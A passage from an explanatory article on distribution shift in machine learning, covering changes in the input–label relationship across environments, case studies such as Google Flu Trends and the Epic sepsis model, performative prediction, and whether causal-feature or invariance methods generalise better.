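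R² measures how closely the models' accuracies in the two settings follow a straight line. If R² were 1, a model's accuracy in training would exactly predict its accuracy in deployment.

The first and last rows show similar losses with opposite causes. In the simulated shift, the younger group supplied 80% of the training records but only 20% of the deployment records. Age is one of the model's inputs, and selecting people by an input cannot change P(Y | X). DISDE should therefore report 0%, as it does, so this row is a useful check on the method.

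R² is highest in the two rows where changed inputs dominate. It follows no clear order in the other five, since the taxi shift is entirely a Y|X shift but has a higher R² than the accident shift. Seven cases, which the researchers picked to cover a wide range, can establish a rough pattern at most.

A loss of accuracy does not show whether a better model was possible, so Liu and colleagues also calculated the relative regret:

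(error of the old model in deployment) / (error of the best model for deployment) − 1.

For the cough rule, this regret is zero at the clinic, where the rule was still the best one, and 42/20 − 1 = 110% in the quarry town. The researchers found small regrets in five comparisons based on older benchmarks, which treat demographic groups as environments. For example, a model might be trained on white men and tested on non-white women. Such benchmarks could hardly have revealed a large Y|X shift.

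### How often the link changed

According to the paper's introduction, Y|X shift was the main cause of the loss in 80% of the pairs of environments where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The main text and appendix put the share at 87.2%, and add that Y|X shift accounted for over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of the pairs. Namkoong, one of the paper's authors, uses the 80% figure in a later talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, but the 87.2% is better documented because the appendix shows the calculation. In 2025 Liu and colleagues revised the paper as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, with eight datasets and 172 pairs, but the new abstract gives neither percentage.

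These percentages are also based on fewer pairs than the main text suggests. It describes all 169 pairs as having large losses, but the appendix gives 169 as the total number of pairs: 50 for each of the three census tasks, 13 for accidents, three for taxis and three for later years. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%. The smallest total that fits both percentages is 47, with 41 pairs above the first threshold and 33 above the second.

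The developers' online guide to the benchmark, *WhyShift* (LJSthu), gives counts for a larger set of 22 settings, using a lower threshold of 5 points.

| Comparison | Pairs losing over 5 points | Mainly Y given X shift |
|---|---|---|
| Census tasks, between states | 283 | 255 |
| Accidents, between states | 25 | 12 |
| Taxi rides, between cities | 5 | 4 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to later years | 4 | 0 |

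(The accident row leaves out models trained in California, because the guide lists 31 pairs for a setting with only 13 deployment states.)

Y|X shift dominates in 90% of the census comparisons between states, but in only about half of the accident comparisons and none of the comparisons over time. The same states recur across the census tasks, so the 283 pairs are far from independent. The results are still strong evidence that P(Y | X) often differs between American states in survey data. We can infer little from them about hospitals, and Liu and colleagues list the lack of medical data among the benchmark's limits.

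None of the 22 methods reliably solved the problem. Combinations of decision trees did well on the deployment data in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy on that data as other models did, so they probably just fitted the training distribution better. Methods that rebalance the training data or enforce fairness between groups did no better than plain XGBoost. Distributionally robust methods, which train for the worst case within a chosen range of possible shifts, ranked high in some settings and low in others. Namkoong suggests this may be because the worst case used by one such method did not resemble any of the real states.

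### From California to Puerto Rico

The income model was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. To find out where the link between inputs and income differed most, the researchers trained one model on data from each place, weighting the records so that both models covered the same mix of inputs. They then fitted a small decision tree to predict how much the two models disagreed. With XGBoost, the tree identified college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

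This suggested collecting new data specifically from that group. The researchers added 250 Puerto Rican records from the group to 20,000 Californian ones, and compared this with adding 250 Puerto Rican records chosen at random. Across five kinds of model, the targeted records were more effective. The researchers got similar results with 100, 200 and 300 records, but describe the case study as preliminary.

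This saves less labelling than it seems to, because the team needed labelled records from Puerto Rico to identify the group, and already had 4,000 of them. The experiment helps show where the next few hundred labels would be most useful. Labels from the new environment can also help in choosing a model's settings, even if the model isn't retrained on them. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy in Puerto Rico instead of California, the tree-based and distributionally robust methods improved substantially.

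The occupations in the group also suggested that a variable was missing. Many of them depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. The census survey asks how well people speak English, but the benchmark's income data omitted the answers. Adding them reduced XGBoost's loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1 and raised its accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%. The other kinds of model also improved.

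Even the improved model is less accurate in Puerto Rico than a rule that predicts a low income for everyone. In these data, 89.4% of Puerto Ricans earned $50,000 or less, so that rule would be 89.4% accurate, almost ten points better than the model. The share in California was only 58.9%. Because incomes are easier to predict in Puerto Rico, comparing the model's accuracy there with accuracy in California hides how poor the result is.

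Judging by the same frequencies, label shift seems to explain part of the result. The odds of a high income in Puerto Rico are about 0.17 times those in California. As in the quiet year, DISDE can count a label shift as a change in P(Y | X). If label shift were the whole explanation, multiplying each person's predicted odds by 0.17 would correct the model. The benchmark's rebalancing methods do not test this correction, because they adjust the training labels without using Puerto Rico's frequencies.

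### Missing variables as an explanation

Liu and colleagues conjecture that Y|X shifts are common in tables because tables leave out much of what affects the label. For example, income depends on economic and political conditions that differ from state to state. They argue that an image or a text usually contains most of what is needed to label it.

The mixture formula shows how the link between inputs and labels could change. Two examples support this explanation, the English variable and the West Virginia employment model of Cai and colleagues, which did much better in Maryland once its inputs included education.

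However, the English variable could have helped simply by indicating where people live. If Californians who speak little English tend to earn less, a model with this variable will predict lower incomes for most Puerto Ricans. Those predictions will be more accurate whatever the reason incomes are lower in Puerto Rico. A direct test would compare people in the two places who have the same inputs and the same level of English. If language were the missing cause, their chances of a high income should be about equal.

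In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that adding English also made no significant difference in South Dakota, where the California model lost 9.9 points, 65% of it from Y|X shift. Some other variable may be missing in that case, but nobody has identified it.

A Y|X shift can also come from a changed mechanism, from selection or, according to Butler and colleagues, from a change in what the records mean. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Once the code existed, patients with the same symptoms received a different label. More sensitive diagnostic tools can also change a patient's recorded cancer stage when the patient's health has not changed.

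The benchmark contains no images or text, so the contrast with them is also untested here. To settle the question, researchers would have to record the suspected variables for many pairs of environments and check how much of each Y|X shift disappears once those variables are included.

### Google Flu Trends

Deployed systems also provide evidence, though their failures seldom have a single cause. Google Flu Trends used the volume of certain web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the same figure, usually about two weeks later. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. Google had built the system to predict the CDC's figures, so a different definition of the outcome cannot explain the error.

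Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the problem had started much earlier. From August 2011 the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. A media panic about flu in one season, which they considered as an explanation, could not account for two years of overestimates, and the system had made no such errors during earlier panics.

They thought a more likely cause was Google's own search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could lead people to make more flu-related searches even if illness had not increased. The mechanism linking flu to searches would then have changed, just as dust changed the mechanism linking disease to coughing.

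The timing fits this account. So does the finding that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the system's errors. But that finding is a correlation, and Google never published the 45 search terms the system used, so outsiders could not check how each one had changed.

Other faults did not come from a changed mechanism. The developers of the original version had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, which made overfitting very likely. They had to remove terms about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu's. Lazer and colleagues called that version "part flu detector, part winter detector", and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

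The revised version also left out useful data. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple forecast from older CDC reports and the time of year, and 0.23 when the two forecasts were combined. Regular recalibration against the CDC's figures would have removed much of the error, whatever its cause. A changed mechanism is a plausible reason for the long run of overestimates, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

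### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Several independent teams, including Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021, found that it often ranked patients poorly and gave unreliable risk estimates. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that its AUC in independent tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

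Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that limited generalisability may have contributed, along with two faults in the old model's design and testing. First, its inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from a high score after the order. The old model no longer performed even moderately well when the researchers counted only its scores from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

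Antibiotics could also be an unstable feature, as donepezil was in the dementia example, if hospitals differ in how soon they order them. These validations did not measure such differences.

The second fault is that the model's developers compared its scores with labels that did not follow clinical criteria. A model can predict sepsis well under one definition and badly under another, even if the disease and its treatment are the same everywhere. Poor results in outside tests are therefore weak evidence that the mechanism changed.

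Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They used the same definition of sepsis in all four and set each system's alert threshold so that the model found 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
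| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A difference in sepsis prevalence cannot by itself explain these results, because it would not change the AUC. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital than sepsis that develops during their stay. If so, a different mix of the two alone would change the AUC, even if each kind of sepsis produced the same signs everywhere.

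Each health system had also fine-tuned the model on its own past records, so the four were using slightly different models. The researchers had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had the blood count that the model needs to be reliable. The study is good evidence that the same product performs differently from place to place, but it does not isolate a change of mechanism.

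The study is more informative about the old model, which scored the same patients in the background. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better in all four systems. Both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, so a change in either cannot explain the gap. The new version had a better design and the benefit of local data, and the study cannot separate their effects.

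### When a prediction changes the outcome

A model's alert is meant to change what happens to a patient, so using the model can alter the link it learned between inputs and labels. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

Alerts could also make the model look more accurate. The 2026 study counts a case as sepsis only if staff order a culture of body fluid and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both could turn an uncertain case into a recorded one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the total could stay the same while recorded cases shifted from patients without alerts to patients with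 them.

Perdomo and colleagues named this situation performative prediction in 2020. The deployment distribution, Q_f, depends on the model f, so changing f changes both the predictions and the data they are tested on. If U is treatment in the mixture formula, alerts change P(u | X) even if the treatment's effect stays the same. Sending asthmatic patients home would also have changed P(u | X) in the pneumonia example.

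Suppose that 40% of patients with certain warning signs deteriorate if untreated and 10% if treated. A model trained before the hospital used alerts predicts a 40% risk for these patients. If alerts then lead the hospital to treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%, all of these patients are treated and only 10% deteriorate. The model now seems to overestimate their risk fourfold. Retraining on the new records lowers the prediction to 10%, so the alerts stop and 40% deteriorate again. Each retraining switches the prediction between 40% and 10%, and each prediction is wrong once the hospital acts on it.

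A more gradual response can lead to a stable prediction. Suppose instead that the share of these patients who receive treatment is twice the predicted risk p. The share who deteriorate is then

0.4 × (1 − 2p) + 0.1 × 2p = 0.4 − 0.6p.

With repeated retraining, the prediction moves from 40% to 16%, 30%, 22% and 27%, and eventually settles at 25%, where it matches the outcome. It settles because each change in the prediction moves the outcome by only 0.6 times as much. If the factor were above 1, the swings would grow until they reached the limits of the response.

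However, the accurate prediction is worse for patients. When the model predicted 40%, the hospital treated 80% of these patients and 16% deteriorated. When it predicted the stable value of 25%, the hospital treated half of them and 25% deteriorated. If a hospital retrained its model only for accuracy, more patients would therefore deteriorate.

Running a model silently, so that nobody sees its scores, removes this feedback and shows how well it predicts outcomes under existing care. Wong and colleagues say that testing both versions silently at the same time would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not switch them off.

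## Do models that use only causes of the outcome hold up better?

Direct causes of the outcome seem like safe inputs for a model that has to work in new environments. In the quarry town, for example, a model that used only age and smoking would have kept its accuracy when the cough rule failed. Many researchers have hoped to make this a general method, and a theorem supports the approach under strict conditions.

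### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose that nature sets the outcome by

Y := f(X_c) + ε,

where X_c stands for the direct causes of Y, and ε, which averages zero, for everything else that affects it. Now let someone set every input from outside, including any inputs that are normally effects of Y. Call the chosen values a, and the part of them that concerns the causes a_c. With squared error as the loss, a predictor g has the expected loss

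E_a[(Y − g(a))²] = (f(a_c) − g(a))² + Var(ε).

If g is f, the first term is zero whatever the values, so the loss is Var(ε) in every environment. Any other predictor does worse for some a, and if both functions are linear, its loss grows without limit as the interventions get larger. Among linear predictors, therefore,

f = the g that minimises max over a of E_a[(Y − g(a))²].

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give a version of this guarantee and list what it assumes:

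- The inputs include every direct cause of Y. The effect of a missing cause ends up in ε, so ε changes whenever that cause does.
- The mechanism for Y is the same in every environment.
- Deployment differs from training only through interventions on the inputs, which may be arbitrarily large.

The model must also have learned f, and regressing Y on its causes may not be enough to learn it. In the simulation where a hidden confounder reversed the slope, X was a cause of Y, but the regression still got the effect of X on Y wrong.

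Even when all this holds, the guarantee covers only the worst case across environments, including those where somebody has set the effects of Y from outside, so that they carry no information about Y. In the cough example, this would be a town where everyone coughs, or nobody does, regardless of illness. In a town where coughing still depends on illness, a model that ignores coughing leaves out useful evidence.

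### What it costs to ignore effects

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which one can calculate this cost. Two independent causes, X₁ and X₂, affect Y, which affects X₃ and X₄:

Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ := Y + noise

X₄ := Y + noise.

X₁, X₂ and every noise term have variance 1. In deployment, the mechanisms of X₁, X₂ and X₃ change, which adds t to each of these variables, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same.

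If all the training averages are zero, the best linear model with all four inputs is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3. Changes in the two causes don't increase the error, because Y moves with them. But the change to X₃'s mechanism shifts the prediction by t/3 without shifting Y, which adds t²/9 to the mean squared error.

| Mean squared error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
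| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only X₁ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| All four, reweighted for shifts up to t | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The model with both causes has the same error at every t, as expected from the theorem. It still does worse than the model with all four inputs until t reaches about 2.4, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. Adding X₄, an effect of the outcome, halves the error of the model with both causes, and the error still doesn't change with t, so an invariant predictor need not use only causes. In practice, it is hard to know in advance which effects will keep their mechanisms.

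The model that uses only X₁ is by far the least stable, even though its only input is a cause of the outcome. It omits X₂, so the first assumption fails and a shift in X₂ directly affects the model's error.

The last row is a compromise for someone who expects a shift but can bound its size. The weight on X₃ falls from 1/3 when no shift is possible to 1/5 for shifts up to 1 and 1/21 for shifts up to 3. Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed anchor regression, a method for finding such compromises in linear models. Reddy and colleagues describe it as a balance between using all inputs and using only causes.

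### Looking for stable predictors in several environments

Few people have a trustworthy causal graph for their data. In 2016 Peters and colleagues proposed invariant causal prediction, a procedure that uses differences between training environments instead:

1. Take every possible subset of the inputs.
2. For each subset, test whether its relation to Y is the same in all training environments.
3. Keep the subsets that pass.
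4. Return only the inputs that appear in every subset kept.

If the mechanism for Y is the same everywhere and no cause is missing, the full set of direct causes should pass the test. Any input that appears in every subset that passes must then be a direct cause. The procedure is deliberately cautious, and its usual weakness is that it identifies very few causes.

In the four-input example, suppose the training environments differ only in X₁. All eight subsets that contain X₁ pass, and X₁ is the only input they share, so the procedure returns X₁ alone. X₁ is a cause of the outcome, but the model that uses only X₁ is the worst in the table. Kostin and colleagues also tried the procedure on measurements of gene activity, where many unrecorded variables affect the genes, and no subset passed.

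They suggest keeping the surviving subsets as candidates and using a few labelled examples from deployment to choose among them. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the good candidates and the bad ones. They prove that no method can reliably do better with far fewer examples. Large shifts make Δ large, so they require fewer examples. In the four-input example, four labelled examples were enough to reject the unstable models when t was large, even with all 16 subsets as candidates. At medium shifts, four examples were too few, and eight did much better.

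Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for inputs such as images, where no single pixel is a cause of anything. It splits the model into a part φ that turns an input into features and a part w that turns features into a prediction. Training then has to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ), provided that in every training environment e, no other w′ has a lower R_e(w′ ∘ φ).

Colored MNIST shows why this can work. Colour predicts the label more reliably in one training environment than in the other, whereas shape is equally reliable in both. The best probability to assign to a red image therefore differs between the environments, and no single w based on colour is optimal in both. This argument requires a loss that scores predicted probabilities. If the loss only counted errors, following colour would satisfy the condition, because it is the most accurate rule in both environments.

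The condition is hard to enforce exactly during training, so the practical version adds a penalty that grows with how much a small change in w would reduce the loss in each environment. Whoever trains the model has to choose the penalty's weight.

IRM can only use differences between the training environments. If the environments in the four-input example differ only in X₁, the model that uses all four inputs is already optimal in each of them, so IRM returns the same model as ordinary training.

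It can also fail when every unstable feature does vary. Suppose a model predicts the severity of a disease, Y, from two laboratory readings:

Z₁ = Y + noise + a

Z₂ = Y + noise + b.

The offsets a and b depend on each hospital's machines. At hospital A both are 0, and at hospital B they are 2 and 1. Neither reading has the same relation to Y at both hospitals, but the combination 2Z₂ − Z₁ does, because the offsets cancel. A method that accepts any relation shared by the training environments will accept this one. At hospital C, where the offsets are 0 and 3, the combination is 6 too high.

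A third training hospital with offsets in a different proportion would have ruled out the combination. More readings allow more such combinations, so a linear problem like this one generally needs more environments than unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a result of this kind for IRM in 2021. They also showed that with non-linear models IRM can fail badly where it is most needed, when deployment data differ enough from the training data.

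### Ordinary training on image benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM, group DRO, CORAL and DANN. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets with several environments each, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the others, and gave every method the same network and 20 randomly chosen settings to try. Including repetitions, they trained 45,900 networks.

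The results depend on how one chooses the settings. In a real application, nobody has labelled data from the hidden environment to guide that choice, so the researchers tried three ways of making it.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best method | Colored MNIST: ordinary | Colored MNIST: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
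| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat the average of ordinary training by more than one point. On four of the datasets, ordinary training also beat the best previously published results, which the researchers attribute mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Much of the progress that earlier papers reported may therefore have come from comparisons with a weak baseline.

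In the Colored MNIST columns, IRM worked as its inventors intended only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the hidden environment. A model scores higher on held-out data from the training environments if it follows the colour, so choosing settings by that score undoes the effect of IRM's penalty. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69% even with settings chosen using data from the hidden environment, compared with about 71% for ordinary training.

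Those six datasets are also a poor test of the idea behind IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the datasets' environments change how the images look but probably not which label an image should have. Such shifts are close to covariate shift, where a flexible model with enough data has little to gain from searching for invariant features. They also ask why anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs.

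Papers continue to report gains from new methods on these datasets. Behnam and Wang argue that IRM targets only one type of invariance, while the right type depends on the causal structure, and they designed their method to identify the right type from the data. It beat ordinary training on three DomainBed datasets by 2 to 4.5 points. But they used a fixed pretrained network and chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy in the test environment. In one check, they trained the whole network and used photographs as the hidden environment, and their method scored 95.0% while ordinary training scored 95.1%. On Colored MNIST, their method reached 45.2%, above the 27.2% of ordinary training but below the 50% expected from random guessing.

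### Sixteen tables of data about people

The image benchmarks compare training methods, but testing whether models that use only causes generalise better requires inputs that people can sort into causes and effects. Nastl and Hardt chose 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted each task's inputs using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. "Causal" inputs almost certainly affect the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect them. "Arguably causal" inputs include these and any others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. "Anticausal" inputs are effects of the outcome.

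One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with environments defined by race. The causal inputs are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke are anticausal. So is having health insurance, because the cost of treatment gives people a reason to get insured.

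| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | none |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each set of inputs, the researchers trained many kinds of model and picked the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models using all inputs were the most accurate both in distribution and out of distribution, up to the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal inputs came next, and those using the causal inputs came last. In all five tasks with anticausal inputs, adding these to the causal inputs improved out-of-distribution accuracy, although anticausal inputs alone were nearly useless and in two tasks failed badly in the new environment.

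IRM and four related methods are designed to find stable relations, but none of them improved on standard models with arguably causal inputs in the eight tasks with enough training environments. Invariant causal prediction, which has the same aim, returned no inputs in five of six tasks.

The researchers used their own judgement to sort inputs into causes and non-causes, so they tested whether sorting mistakes could explain the results. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these sets did better than using every input. The exception was a task about whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. There, leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new environments, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

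This is strong evidence against the recipe as practical advice for such tables, but some of the comparisons are less informative than the score of 16 out of 16 suggests. In seven tasks, the models with causal inputs did little more than predict the more common label for everyone. In the diabetes task, even that rule comes within about a percentage point of the best model, so accuracy can hardly tell the sets of inputs apart. (The researchers report that their findings also hold for balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.)

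Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory", because its assumptions are unlikely to hold in this kind of data. They invite supporters of causal methods to produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed.

A few later results go some way towards that. *CAFE* (2026) presents a method that constructs new inputs from the recorded ones, using an approximate causal structure as a loose guide. On census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three shifts, a rival method guided by correlations did worse than using the raw inputs. This supports using causal knowledge to construct inputs, which is a weaker claim than saying models should use only causes.

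*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on intensive-care patients aged 75 or under and tested them on older ones. A model that used only direct causes of the outcome predicted well for the older patients, but a version that used all the variables did better.

The clearest success comes from a different kind of data, the variables inside a language model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses them to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The variables that causally contribute to the answer remained the most reliable predictors on new kinds of input. Researchers can change a variable inside a language model and observe the effect, so they know much more about what causes the model's answers than anyone knows about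 what causes unemployment.

### Why did using everything work better?

The shifts may have been too mild for the worst-case guarantee to matter, which could explain why using all inputs gave higher accuracy in the new environments. In the four-input example, the model with all inputs performs better until t reaches 2.4. In similar simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal inputs also gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong.

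Mild shifts do not explain the size of the drops in performance. If the causal models had satisfied the theorem's assumptions, they would have performed worse in the original environment but lost less in a new one, like the model with both causes in the table. In seven of the 16 tasks, the models with all inputs had a significantly smaller drop than the causal ones. The causal model had a significantly smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital, where it simply predicted the more common label. So something else must have made the causal models unstable.

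The simplest possible explanation is that the causal sets leave out some causes. The researchers deliberately kept these sets small, and five inputs are unlikely to cover every cause of death in hospital. A model with such a set resembles the model with only X₁, whose error rises by t², compared with only t²/9 for the model with all four inputs. The arguably causal sets should be closer to complete, and their drops were indistinguishable from those of the full sets in 15 of the 16 tasks. However, in nine tasks the arguably causal set contains more than three-quarters of all the inputs, so similar results are expected there.

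Reddy and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to hidden confounding. They argue that non-causal inputs help because they act as proxies for the confounder. They tested five training methods on eight of the same tables. The figures are average accuracies in new environments.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
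| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The slides for the team's 2026 conference presentation, *When Shifts Happen*, give the same accuracies. Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal inputs. Adding the rest changes XGBoost's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowers the accuracy of three other methods. These results fit the missing-causes explanation at least as well as the proxy explanation, because the inputs most likely to be mere proxies contribute least. They also qualify the finding of Nastl and Hardt, who compared the best model for each set of inputs, because using every input is not always best for a given training method.

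The direct evidence for confounding is weak. In their preprint, Reddy and colleagues estimate four kinds of shift in each table, find that none is zero, and take this as a sign of hidden confounding. Changed mechanisms or selection could produce the same result.

One of the four estimates also cannot be right. It measures how much the environment reveals about the label once the inputs are known. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information, but the estimate is about 2 for seven of the eight tables. The identity that contradicted the team's theorem also gives this quantity from the other three:

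I(Y; E | X) = I(X; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(X; E).

For the diabetes table, the identity gives 0.06 instead of the reported 2.13. If the other estimates are roughly correct, the link between inputs and labels differs between environments, but by much less than the preprint suggests.

The causes may also affect the outcome differently in different environments, in which case even using all of them would not help. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists take such differences for granted. For instance, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. The same thing may have happened in the pupils' task, where a clear cause made predictions worse in new environments, but the researchers could not explain why.

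Another reply is that the benchmarks contain too few harmful shifts. If the mechanisms that produce the outcome's effects changed little between the chosen environments, a study could not show the advantage of leaving those effects out of the model. Nastl and Hardt offer a related explanation, arguing that if each environment is a reweighted version of the others, with no weight equal to zero, the best predictor for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs (a covariate shift), but not in general. The quarry town, for example, is a reweighted version of the original town but has a different best rule.

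They also say causal methods may be more useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, as in the asthma example, and for predicting deaths in hospital after a change of record system. In both tasks, someone can say beforehand which relationship in the data is likely to change.

These explanations make different predictions, so experiments could separate them:

- If the shifts were too mild, strengthening the same shift step by step should eventually put a model with a complete set of causes ahead.
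- If causes were missing, recording them should remove most of the causal models' extra loss of accuracy, even when the new variables have no connection with the old inputs.
- If non-causal inputs serve as proxies for a hidden confounder, they should add little once someone records the confounder. Inputs that help because they are effects of the outcome, like coughing, should remain useful.
- If the mechanism for the outcome differs, a model with every cause should still lose accuracy among people who match on all of them.

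Census tables allow few of these experiments, but a physical system built for the purpose would allow most of them. Kostin and colleagues used data from one such system, the Causal Chamber, which includes a tunnel with lights and sensors where researchers can intervene on chosen parts. Researchers could strengthen an intervention, hide a variable from the model or restore it, and each time compare a model that uses only causal inputs with one that uses all inputs. They would learn which explanations can produce the pattern in the 16 tables. To learn which explanations did produce it, they would still have to record the suspected missing variables in those tables.

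## Does higher test accuracy mean higher accuracy elsewhere?

In the 16 tabular datasets that Nastl and Hardt studied, the inputs that gave the highest accuracy on familiar data also gave the highest accuracy in new environments. Researchers have found a similar pattern when comparing whole models. If this pattern held everywhere, accuracy on an ordinary test set would overstate models' accuracy in deployment, but the models would still rank in the same order.

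### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined the pattern with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of similar training examples, to large neural networks. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on the first and plotted each model's accuracy on that distribution (in-distribution) against its accuracy on the second (out-of-distribution).

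Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the scale stretches the region near 100%, where each extra percentage point is harder to gain. The plotted points often fell close to a straight line on this scale.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
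|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CINIC-10, drawn from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
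| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's size, its settings, the training time or the amount of training data moved it along the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, models trained by ERM stay within one percentage point of the line.

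Under some shifts, there is no linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On Camelyon17, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The linear fits were also weak in most of the WhyShift comparisons where P(Y | X) had changed.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Suppose the labels −1 and 1 are equally common, and the d inputs for label y are normally distributed around yμ, each with variance σ². A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). In deployment, let μ be multiplied by α and moved a distance β in a random direction Δ, and let σ be multiplied by γ. Then

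probit of new accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of old accuracy + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

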